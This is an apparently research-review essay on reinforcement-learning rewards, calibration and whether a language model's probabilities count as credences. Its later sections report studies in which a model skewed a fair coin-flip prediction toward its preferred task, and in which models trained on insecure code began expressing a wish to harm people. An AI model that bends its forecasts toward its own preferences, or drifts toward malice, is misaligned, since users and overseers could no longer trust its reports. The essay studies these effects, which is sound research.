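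Deka traced most of the lost accuracy to dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step in the recipe that made the noisy reward term 3.6 to 15 times too large. Removing this step and comparing each sample only with the others recovered most of that accuracy. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce usable forecasts, but they give little reason to prefer it when labelled answers are available.

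### Estimating an answer's probability from samples

When a model writes free text, many wordings and lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, so we can't read π(a) directly. During training, we have to estimate it from how often the answer a appears in a group of samples.

*Qwen-Audio-Jev* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimate that needs only samples, although its model answers questions about audio from listed options. The Brier score contains the term Σ π(a)², which is the chance that two independent samples agree. The method therefore rewards each sample for being right and penalises it for matching the others. On average this is twice the reward c − π(a), because the share of the other samples that match a is an unbiased estimate of π(a). The paper reports Brier scores but no ECE.

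Sinha and colleagues, whose collapse theorem appeared earlier, use the second reward. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. They prove that, with exact probabilities, training converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, the distance between the policy's distribution and the target was 0.003 with this method, compared with 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL, which is designed to preserve variety. On a four-dimensional grid the advantage was smaller, with distances of 0.00037 and 0.00052.

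They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on HypoSpace, where each problem has a known set of valid solutions. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean formulas | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

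These are large gains in coverage, but coverage doesn't measure calibration. The published algorithm passes the scaled rewards to a standard GRPO update. If that update divides by the standard deviation, the scaling has no effect on a question with a single right answer, because all the right samples in a group have the same scaled reward, all the wrong ones have zero, and the division removes the scale. The method helps on HypoSpace because several different solutions earn a reward.

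Even without that division, group frequencies are noisy. In a group of eight, the frequency of an answer with a probability of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.16. Subtracting such an estimate adds noise but no bias, provided each sample is left out of its own estimate and baseline. Dividing by it adds bias, because an answer that never appears in the group can't receive its large reward. With groups of eight and the group mean as baseline, the river model would settle at 0.72 instead of 0.70. For any clue that is right more than 87.5% of the time, it would go to 1.

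Larger groups reduce this bias, but they also allow very small frequencies, which produce very large rewards. In Sinha and colleagues' tests on causal graphs, with the loosest limit on the size of the scaled rewards, coverage rose from 17.6% with groups of 4 to 41.0% with groups of 16, then fell to 32.1% with groups of 32.

The estimate also depends on how training groups the answers. If a checker treats "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers, each is rarer than the meaning they share. Both rewards would then favour spreading the same answer over more wordings. HypoSpace avoids this because a program can test whether two solutions are equivalent, but ordinary prose needs a judge to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

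### What reward-proportional sampling matches

A distribution proportional to reward is a forecast only under certain conditions, such as when every question has exactly one right answer and the reward is 1 or 0. Inverse probability scaling then trains the model to match how often each answer is right. The prime question has two right answers, 23 and 29. Both earn 1, so each gets a probability of 0.5, although both are certainly right.

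The first reward has the same limitation. Suppose one answer is acceptable on 90% of similar questions and another on 50%, with both acceptable on some. The policy settles at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 under the reward c − π, and at 0.64 and 0.36 under c/π. Neither pair can match the answers' chances of being right, because those sum to 1.4 and a policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are also trained to sample finished outputs in proportion to their reward. In 2024 Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way, using the model's own probability for a whole text as the reward. The target was therefore a posterior over missing text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer. This posterior is a forecast of the missing text and doesn't guarantee that the text is true.

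With a right-or-wrong reward, the usual GFlowNet training doesn't settle at 0.7 on the river questions. It matches log-probabilities to log-rewards, so it averages the logarithm of the reward over questions the model can't tell apart. A wrong answer needs a small positive reward to keep the logarithm finite. With a reward of 0.01, the odds of A are 100^0.4, or about 6.3, which is a probability of 0.86. A smaller reward for wrong answers would raise that probability further.

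FlowRL applies similar training to reasoning models, but its target is proportional to the exponential of the reward, like the target under a KL penalty. Its probabilities therefore depend on a chosen scale and aren't chances of being right. Two outcomes with equal rewards should still get equal probabilities if the reference model doesn't favour either. When FlowRL concentrated on one of several equally good regions in the grid experiment, it therefore also missed its own target.

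### Rewarding agreement among right answers

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). A right response gets a reward equal to the share of the other responses that agree with it, and a wrong response gets one equal to the share that disagree. A judge decides whether two responses mean the same thing. Training adds this semantic reward to the right-or-wrong reward, with a weight that grows over time.

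The target for agreement is 1 when the response is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the target isn't a probability of being right. With only two possible answers, the agreement reward on the river questions averages 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to A. The right-or-wrong reward has the same average, so both are highest when q is 1.

CSR does change the best policy when there are more than two possible answers and none has a better than even chance of being correct. Suppose three answers have chances of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If both parts of the reward have equal weight, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, whereas under a right-or-wrong reward it would always choose the first answer. The CSR probabilities reflect some of the uncertainty but overstate the first answer's chance of being correct.

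Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA with eight responses per question. They measured confidence as exp(−H), where H is the entropy over groups of responses with the same meaning. If the responses split 70/30 between two meanings, the confidence is 0.54, close to the 0.58 chance that a sampled answer is right if the split is calibrated. The table shows the average ECE over HotpotQA and three other question sets. The RLCR column uses stated confidence, so differences between it and the other columns may come from how confidence is expressed as well as from the reward.

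| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

CSR had the lowest error in each row, even though its reward isn't proper. The models answered only about a quarter of HotpotQA questions correctly, so on many questions probably no answer had an even chance of being right. On these, discouraging repeated wrong answers makes the model less overconfident. There is no theoretical reason to expect the same benefit where a model usually has a good clue. In some cases, CSR also led to lower accuracy than the right-or-wrong reward. The Llama model answered 27.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly after CSR, compared with 30.8% after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

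### Reinforcement learning that predicts text

Reinforcement pre-training, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to the original task of predicting existing text. The model reasons before predicting the next token and earns 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. But this reward is the linear score, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If "river" follows a phrase 30% of the time, every other token is rarer, and the model can't tell the cases apart by reasoning, the best policy predicts "river" every time instead of 30% of the time.

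Subtracting the prediction's frequency among the samples would make the reward proper, but the choice of probability matters. If training instead subtracted the answer-token probability after the reasoning, a chain that solved the problem with certainty would earn 1 − 1 = 0, and a chain that left the model evenly split between the right answer and one wrong one would also average 0. The reward would then discourage confident mistakes without encouraging reasoning that resolves the doubt. Subtracting the answer's frequency over all chains avoids this, because a right answer keeps earning a positive reward until nearly every chain reaches it.

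RLP, a later method from researchers at Nvidia, rewards a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token. This reward is a log score for the forecast made after the reasoning, so it is proper for that forecast. It would penalise the premature certainty of ordinary reasoning models. In the earlier example with ten chains of reasoning about the rivers, the reasoning model's average log loss is 1.94, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 after every chain.

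### The cost in accuracy

A policy that samples answers at their calibrated frequencies is less accurate on a single try. On the river questions, it is right 58% of the time instead of 70%. When the options are listed, a program can easily avoid this loss by reading all the probabilities and choosing the largest.

When a model reasons before answering, finding its most common answer usually takes many samples. Greedy decoding takes less compute but may not reach that answer. In the parity experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues, it always produced a guess. A developer who wants one good answer with the least compute therefore has a reason to prefer the right-or-wrong reward, even though the output probabilities then no longer serve as a forecast.

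## Whether a policy's probabilities can be read as credences

After enough training on a right-or-wrong reward, a model gives A a probability close to 1 on the river questions. Many people would call that number the model's confidence that A is the longer river. It could also be a prediction of what a certain character would write, just a disposition to act, a forecast of the model's own next token, or a mixture of belief and preference. Another view is that the model's belief is found in the confidence it states.

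### From tokens to propositions

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they say a model is 75% confident, and whether such claims could be true. They conclude that most researchers mean them literally. Researchers who want honest models need more than calibrated numbers, because a model could produce such numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

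Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A small network given a language model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether the sentence being processed is true. The model therefore has some information about truth, but that information need not be a belief. The small network could make the same predictions if the model had desires whose strength correlated with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

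Measuring a model's credence is a separate problem, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than propositions. Suppose we ask a model whether river A is longer than river B, and its next-token probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Sure", 0.20 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for unrelated words. If we count only "Yes", the model's credence is 0.50. Adding "Sure" makes it 0.60, and dividing that by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" makes it 0.75.

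Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last rule ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 50% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all of these probabilities. These difficulties are smaller when a question has two named options, or when researchers group sampled answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

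Another problem with answer frequencies is that they depend on how the user samples. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, avoids distortion because it reproduces the probabilities learned in training. This defence works best for a base model. Reinforcement learning usually samples at temperature 1 too, but after it the probabilities at that setting reflect reward as well as prediction.

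The answer also depends on what a credence is. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that help cause behaviour, while behaviourists derive them from a pattern of choices. Keeling and Street think language model researchers mean the mentalist sense, since these researchers hope to learn how a model works inside and rarely test whether its choices are consistent.

### A prediction of what a character would write

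On one view, a reward-trained model is still a predictor, but of a narrower kind of text. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" that RLHF produces the base model's predictions given some condition. Korbak and colleagues' result supports this hypothesis for an ideal policy under a KL penalty.

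Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. If the reward is 1 when a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, the trained model predicts images given that there is a cat. But a reward for images that people find beautiful fits several conditions. The model might predict images from a more beautiful world, or images made by someone eager for the rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which would give the update a clearer meaning.

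In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose more specifically that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would write it. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, though the training was otherwise nearly the same. This makes sense if training changes the model's picture of the character, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

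They also observe that, outside conversations, post-trained models write much like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file.

Even if this view is correct, the probability doesn't have to reflect uncertainty about the rivers. If the Assistant always gives its best guess, an accurate predictor of its answer puts probability 1 on A, even though A is right only 70% of the time. The predictor is predicting what the Assistant character will say, so the character's own uncertainty would have to appear in its words.

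An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purely predictive version. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's task. Heads leads to a simple dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails leads to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

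The task that follows a fair coin flip should not affect someone's prediction of the result. If the base model's odds on this prompt were even, a Bayesian update to odds of 88 to 1 would need evidence 88 times more likely under heads than under tails, and the message contains no such evidence. Marks and colleagues mention several possible explanations. The network may have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or the model may be predicting stories in which events tend to favor the Assistant.

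The last explanation preserves the predictive view but makes it hard to test, because almost any distortion could count as an accurate prediction of a sufficiently odd story. Testing it requires specifying the condition in advance and using it to predict the model's probabilities on new text.

Hubinger and colleagues see mode collapse as another warning sign, because a model that reached Korbak's ideal would keep the base model's variety among equally good answers. A reader commenting on their piece doubts that developers use a KL penalty strong enough for the Bayesian account to hold, and suggests that training may resemble an update on data in which every example appears 50 times. The persistent loss of forecasting ability in *Predicting vs. Acting* also suggests that training does more than select among the base model's predictions.

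### Dispositions to act

A simpler view is that a policy's probabilities describe what the model tends to do and don't represent beliefs. The definition of a policy doesn't require them to. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus asks whether it still makes sense to think of text-davinci-002's outputs as "probabilities", and remarks that the model behaves more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator.

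The river questions are the best argument against reading a policy's probabilities as credences. A right-or-wrong reward leads to the same probability whether the clues are weak or strong, so that probability can't be a degree of belief in A. In the coin game with unequal stakes, the best policy's 0.7 came from the payoffs alone.

However, many philosophers define credences by their connection with action. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a degree of belief is, roughly, the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain how he made this precise. An agent chooses among gambles that each pay one thing if a proposition is true and another if it is false. The expected value of such a gamble is

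P(true) · U(first prize) + P(false) · U(second prize)

where P is the agent's credence and U is how much the agent values each prize. If the agent's preferences among many gambles are consistent enough, they determine the credences, and also the values up to a choice of zero point and unit. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for a more general set of choices.

A single answer probability reflects the model's choice under only one penalty for a wrong answer, but we can observe more choices by varying the penalty. Suppose a model answers A when the penalty is 2 points and declines to answer when it is 3. By the threshold formula for guessing, it behaves as if its credence in A were between 0.67 and 0.75. The model might give A a probability of 1 whenever it answers, in which case we couldn't infer this credence from the answer-token probability.

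The disposition view therefore seems right about the single number, but the model could still have credences. On a behaviourist account, a model whose choices stay consistent across many stakes and questions would have them. A mentalist would also want evidence of an internal state that causes those choices.

### Forecasts of the model's own next token

A policy's probabilities always accurately forecast the model's own next action. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7, it will write A in about 70% of samples at temperature 1. We could therefore call that probability a credence about what the model will do next. Philosophers disagree about whether people can have such credences while they are still deciding what to do.

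In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates two claims about people choosing among options. The weak thesis is that they don't give any option a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that they don't give the options probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, partly with arguments about betting.

The usual way to measure someone's credence is to find the largest share of a bet's prize they will pay for the bet. Spohn argues that this fails for bets on one's own actions. In Rabinowicz's example, you prefer B to A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, you buy it and do A, because the net gain is 5. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, you refuse it because the gain is only 2, although the price is two thirds of the prize in both cases. Your willingness to bet depends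 on the gain, so no fixed ratio of price to prize can represent a credence.

Levi considers someone who prefers action A and can choose, together, what to do and whether to bet that they will do A. They should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize for the bet, because they can do A and win. If betting measures credence, they must be certain that they will do A. But Levi holds that an action isn't a real option for someone who is certain they won't perform it. A would then be the only option, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

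Rabinowicz replies that such arguments show only that bets are a poor way to measure these credences, since offering the bet changes what the person is likely to do. The credences could still exist and even be useful. For example, you might spend less time considering an unattractive option that you think you are unlikely to choose.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts that people can assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between without contradiction. But he calls these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation because they are no help in calculating the value of the options. Alan Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and suggests many theoretical uses for them. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction as a claim about evidence, that someone deciding what to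 do can't rationally take into account predictions of what they are likely to do.

James Joyce, another critic of Levi, accepts something close to this. According to Liu and Price, Joyce thinks deciding involves beliefs that make themselves true. As you come to favour A, you become more confident that you will choose it, and this confidence is evidence that you will. You can therefore ignore earlier evidence about what you were likely to do. Ramsey would call the same state an intention, and Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about which states should be called beliefs.

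*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a person whose thoughts scientists can control through a brain chip. If the scientists say they will send the person for a walk at lunchtime, the person can predict the walk without having decided on it. A decision to walk would also give the person a view of their future, but one based on reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely.

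By this test, a reward-trained model's probability for A is closer to an intention than to a prediction, because training set it according to what earned reward. As a forecast of the model's own output, it is also trivially well calibrated, because the sampling program uses it to draw the next token. If the network gives A a probability of 0.2, A appears 20% of the time, and the same holds for any other probability.

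Log loss gives the same result, since no forecast of a model's samples has a lower expected loss than the distribution that produced them. Rewarding a model for predicting its own samples would push its probabilities towards 0 and 1, where the expected loss is zero, and the model would become perfectly predictable without learning anything about rivers.

A person who chooses between A and B determines which one happens, but a network sets only the probability of each, and a random number generator then picks one. Anyone who knew that the probability of A was 0.7 could have a credence of 0.7 that the next token will be A. Spohn's and Levi's arguments don't rule out such a credence, but it is about the outcome of a random draw.

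A model's forecasts of its later tokens can be wrong. Levi allows people to predict their own future choices the way they predict other people's. Similarly, a model about to reason through a problem may be unable to tell which answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models' ability to tell this in advance and found that it was associated with good calibration in base models. Yet even a perfect forecast would only predict the model's output, not whether that output is correct. After RLVR, the river model could correctly predict that it will answer A 98% of the time and still be right only 70% of the time.

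### Belief mixed with preference

The soft Q-value formulas suggest that a policy's probability contains a credence, but combined with the value of each outcome. Suppose a model earns a for answering A when A is right, b for answering B when B is right, and 0 for any wrong answer. Let p be its credence in A. Under a KL penalty, the best policy raises the log-odds of A above the reference model's by

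Δ = [p · a − (1 − p) · b] / β

Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.7, so Δ = 0.847. Many combinations of credence, reward and penalty produce exactly this policy.

| Reward for a right A | Reward for a right B | β | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
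| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

With twice the reward for a right A, the model favours A even though its credence in B is higher. If we know the rewards, the reference model and β, and training has reached the best policy, we can recover the credence:

p = (b + βΔ) / (a + b)

Without that knowledge, we can't separate belief from value in the policy's probability. With no KL penalty, the best policy gives A a probability of 1 whenever p is greater than b/(a + b), so even if we knew the rewards exactly, we could infer only a lower limit on p.

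Changing the stakes can help here too, if the model has learned to respond to different rewards stated in the prompt. If its credence in A is 0.7, the two answers have equal expected reward when a right A earns 3 points and a right B earns 7. At those stakes, a policy trained with a KL penalty would give the same odds as the reference model, whatever the value of β. We could therefore find the credence by varying the rewards until the two models' odds match, much as Ramsey looked for gambles that an agent values equally.

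The coin experiment is good evidence that preference can affect what looks like a prediction. Marks and colleagues also tested each pair of tasks with heads and tails swapped, which suggests a way to separate preference from belief. Suppose belief contributes x to the log-odds of heads, and preference adds v when heads leads to the better task and subtracts v when tails does. Averaging the log-odds from the two versions then gives x. This works only if preference has an equally strong effect in both versions.

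The main weakness of this view is that every policy is optimal for some reward, so we can always split a policy into a belief and a reward. Finding a split therefore doesn't show that the model contains a belief. The evidence would be much stronger if a credence inferred from the model's choices at one set of stakes also predicted its choices at others, but we can't test this on a policy trained with one fixed reward.

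### Can a scoring rule create a belief?

When a model is trained to state its confidence under a proper scoring rule, the stated confidence is the strongest candidate for a credence, because it refers to whether the answer is right and training scores it on that basis. Whether it is a credence depends on what scoring rules do. Savage's classic 1971 theory explains how to use them to elicit probabilities that a person already has.

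*Beliefs*, a set of lecture notes on measuring beliefs, describes the standard setup. A person with a true belief p announces a number q and receives a payment that depends on q and on what happens. The theory uses the person's own p to calculate the expected payment, so it takes the belief as given and shows when reporting it truthfully maximizes that payment.

It also assumes that people care only about the average payment. Suppose the payment is 1 − (q − y)², where q is the announced probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a cautious person values each payment at its square root. If this person's belief is 0.7, their best announcement is about 0.65. Elicitation therefore also faces the problem of separating belief from value. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that we need to know everything that shapes an agent's attitude to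 uncertainty before we can use a proper rule to elicit its belief.

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this difficulty by maximising average reward directly, provided that developers don't divide by the group's standard deviation. But it doesn't start with a given p. Under RLCR, the reward that Damani and colleagues used for calibration, the best confidence to state is the fraction of answers that are right among cases the network can't tell apart. The network may not have estimated this fraction before training.

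On HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities after ordinary RLVR ranked answers about as well as the RLCR model's stated confidence did, which suggests that some of the necessary information was already available. Training on confidence may therefore have taught the model to report information it already had, to compute a new estimate, or both.

An estimate created by training could still be a credence. Weather forecasters also learn from the scores of their past forecasts, and we still call their estimates beliefs. On a functional account, a state counts as a credence if it responds to evidence and guides action, however the model acquired it.

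Keeling and Street give two reasons to doubt that a model's stated confidence reveals a credence. First, the model samples the number, so it could have stated a different one. This matters less after RLCR, because the trained model usually gave similar numbers when it repeated its analysis. Second, a model could learn to give calibrated reports by imitation, without any underlying state of confidence. Training on a score doesn't rule this out, because such training rewards an accurate number whatever role that number plays in the rest of the model's behaviour.

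It would be better evidence that a model's stated probabilities are credences if they were consistent with its other behaviour. A model that states 0.7 for A should state about 0.3 for B, answer when an error loses 2 points, and decline when it loses 3. RLCR models roughly met the first condition on HotpotQA but often failed it on unfamiliar datasets, so the probabilities they stated on those datasets can't all be the credences of a coherent believer.
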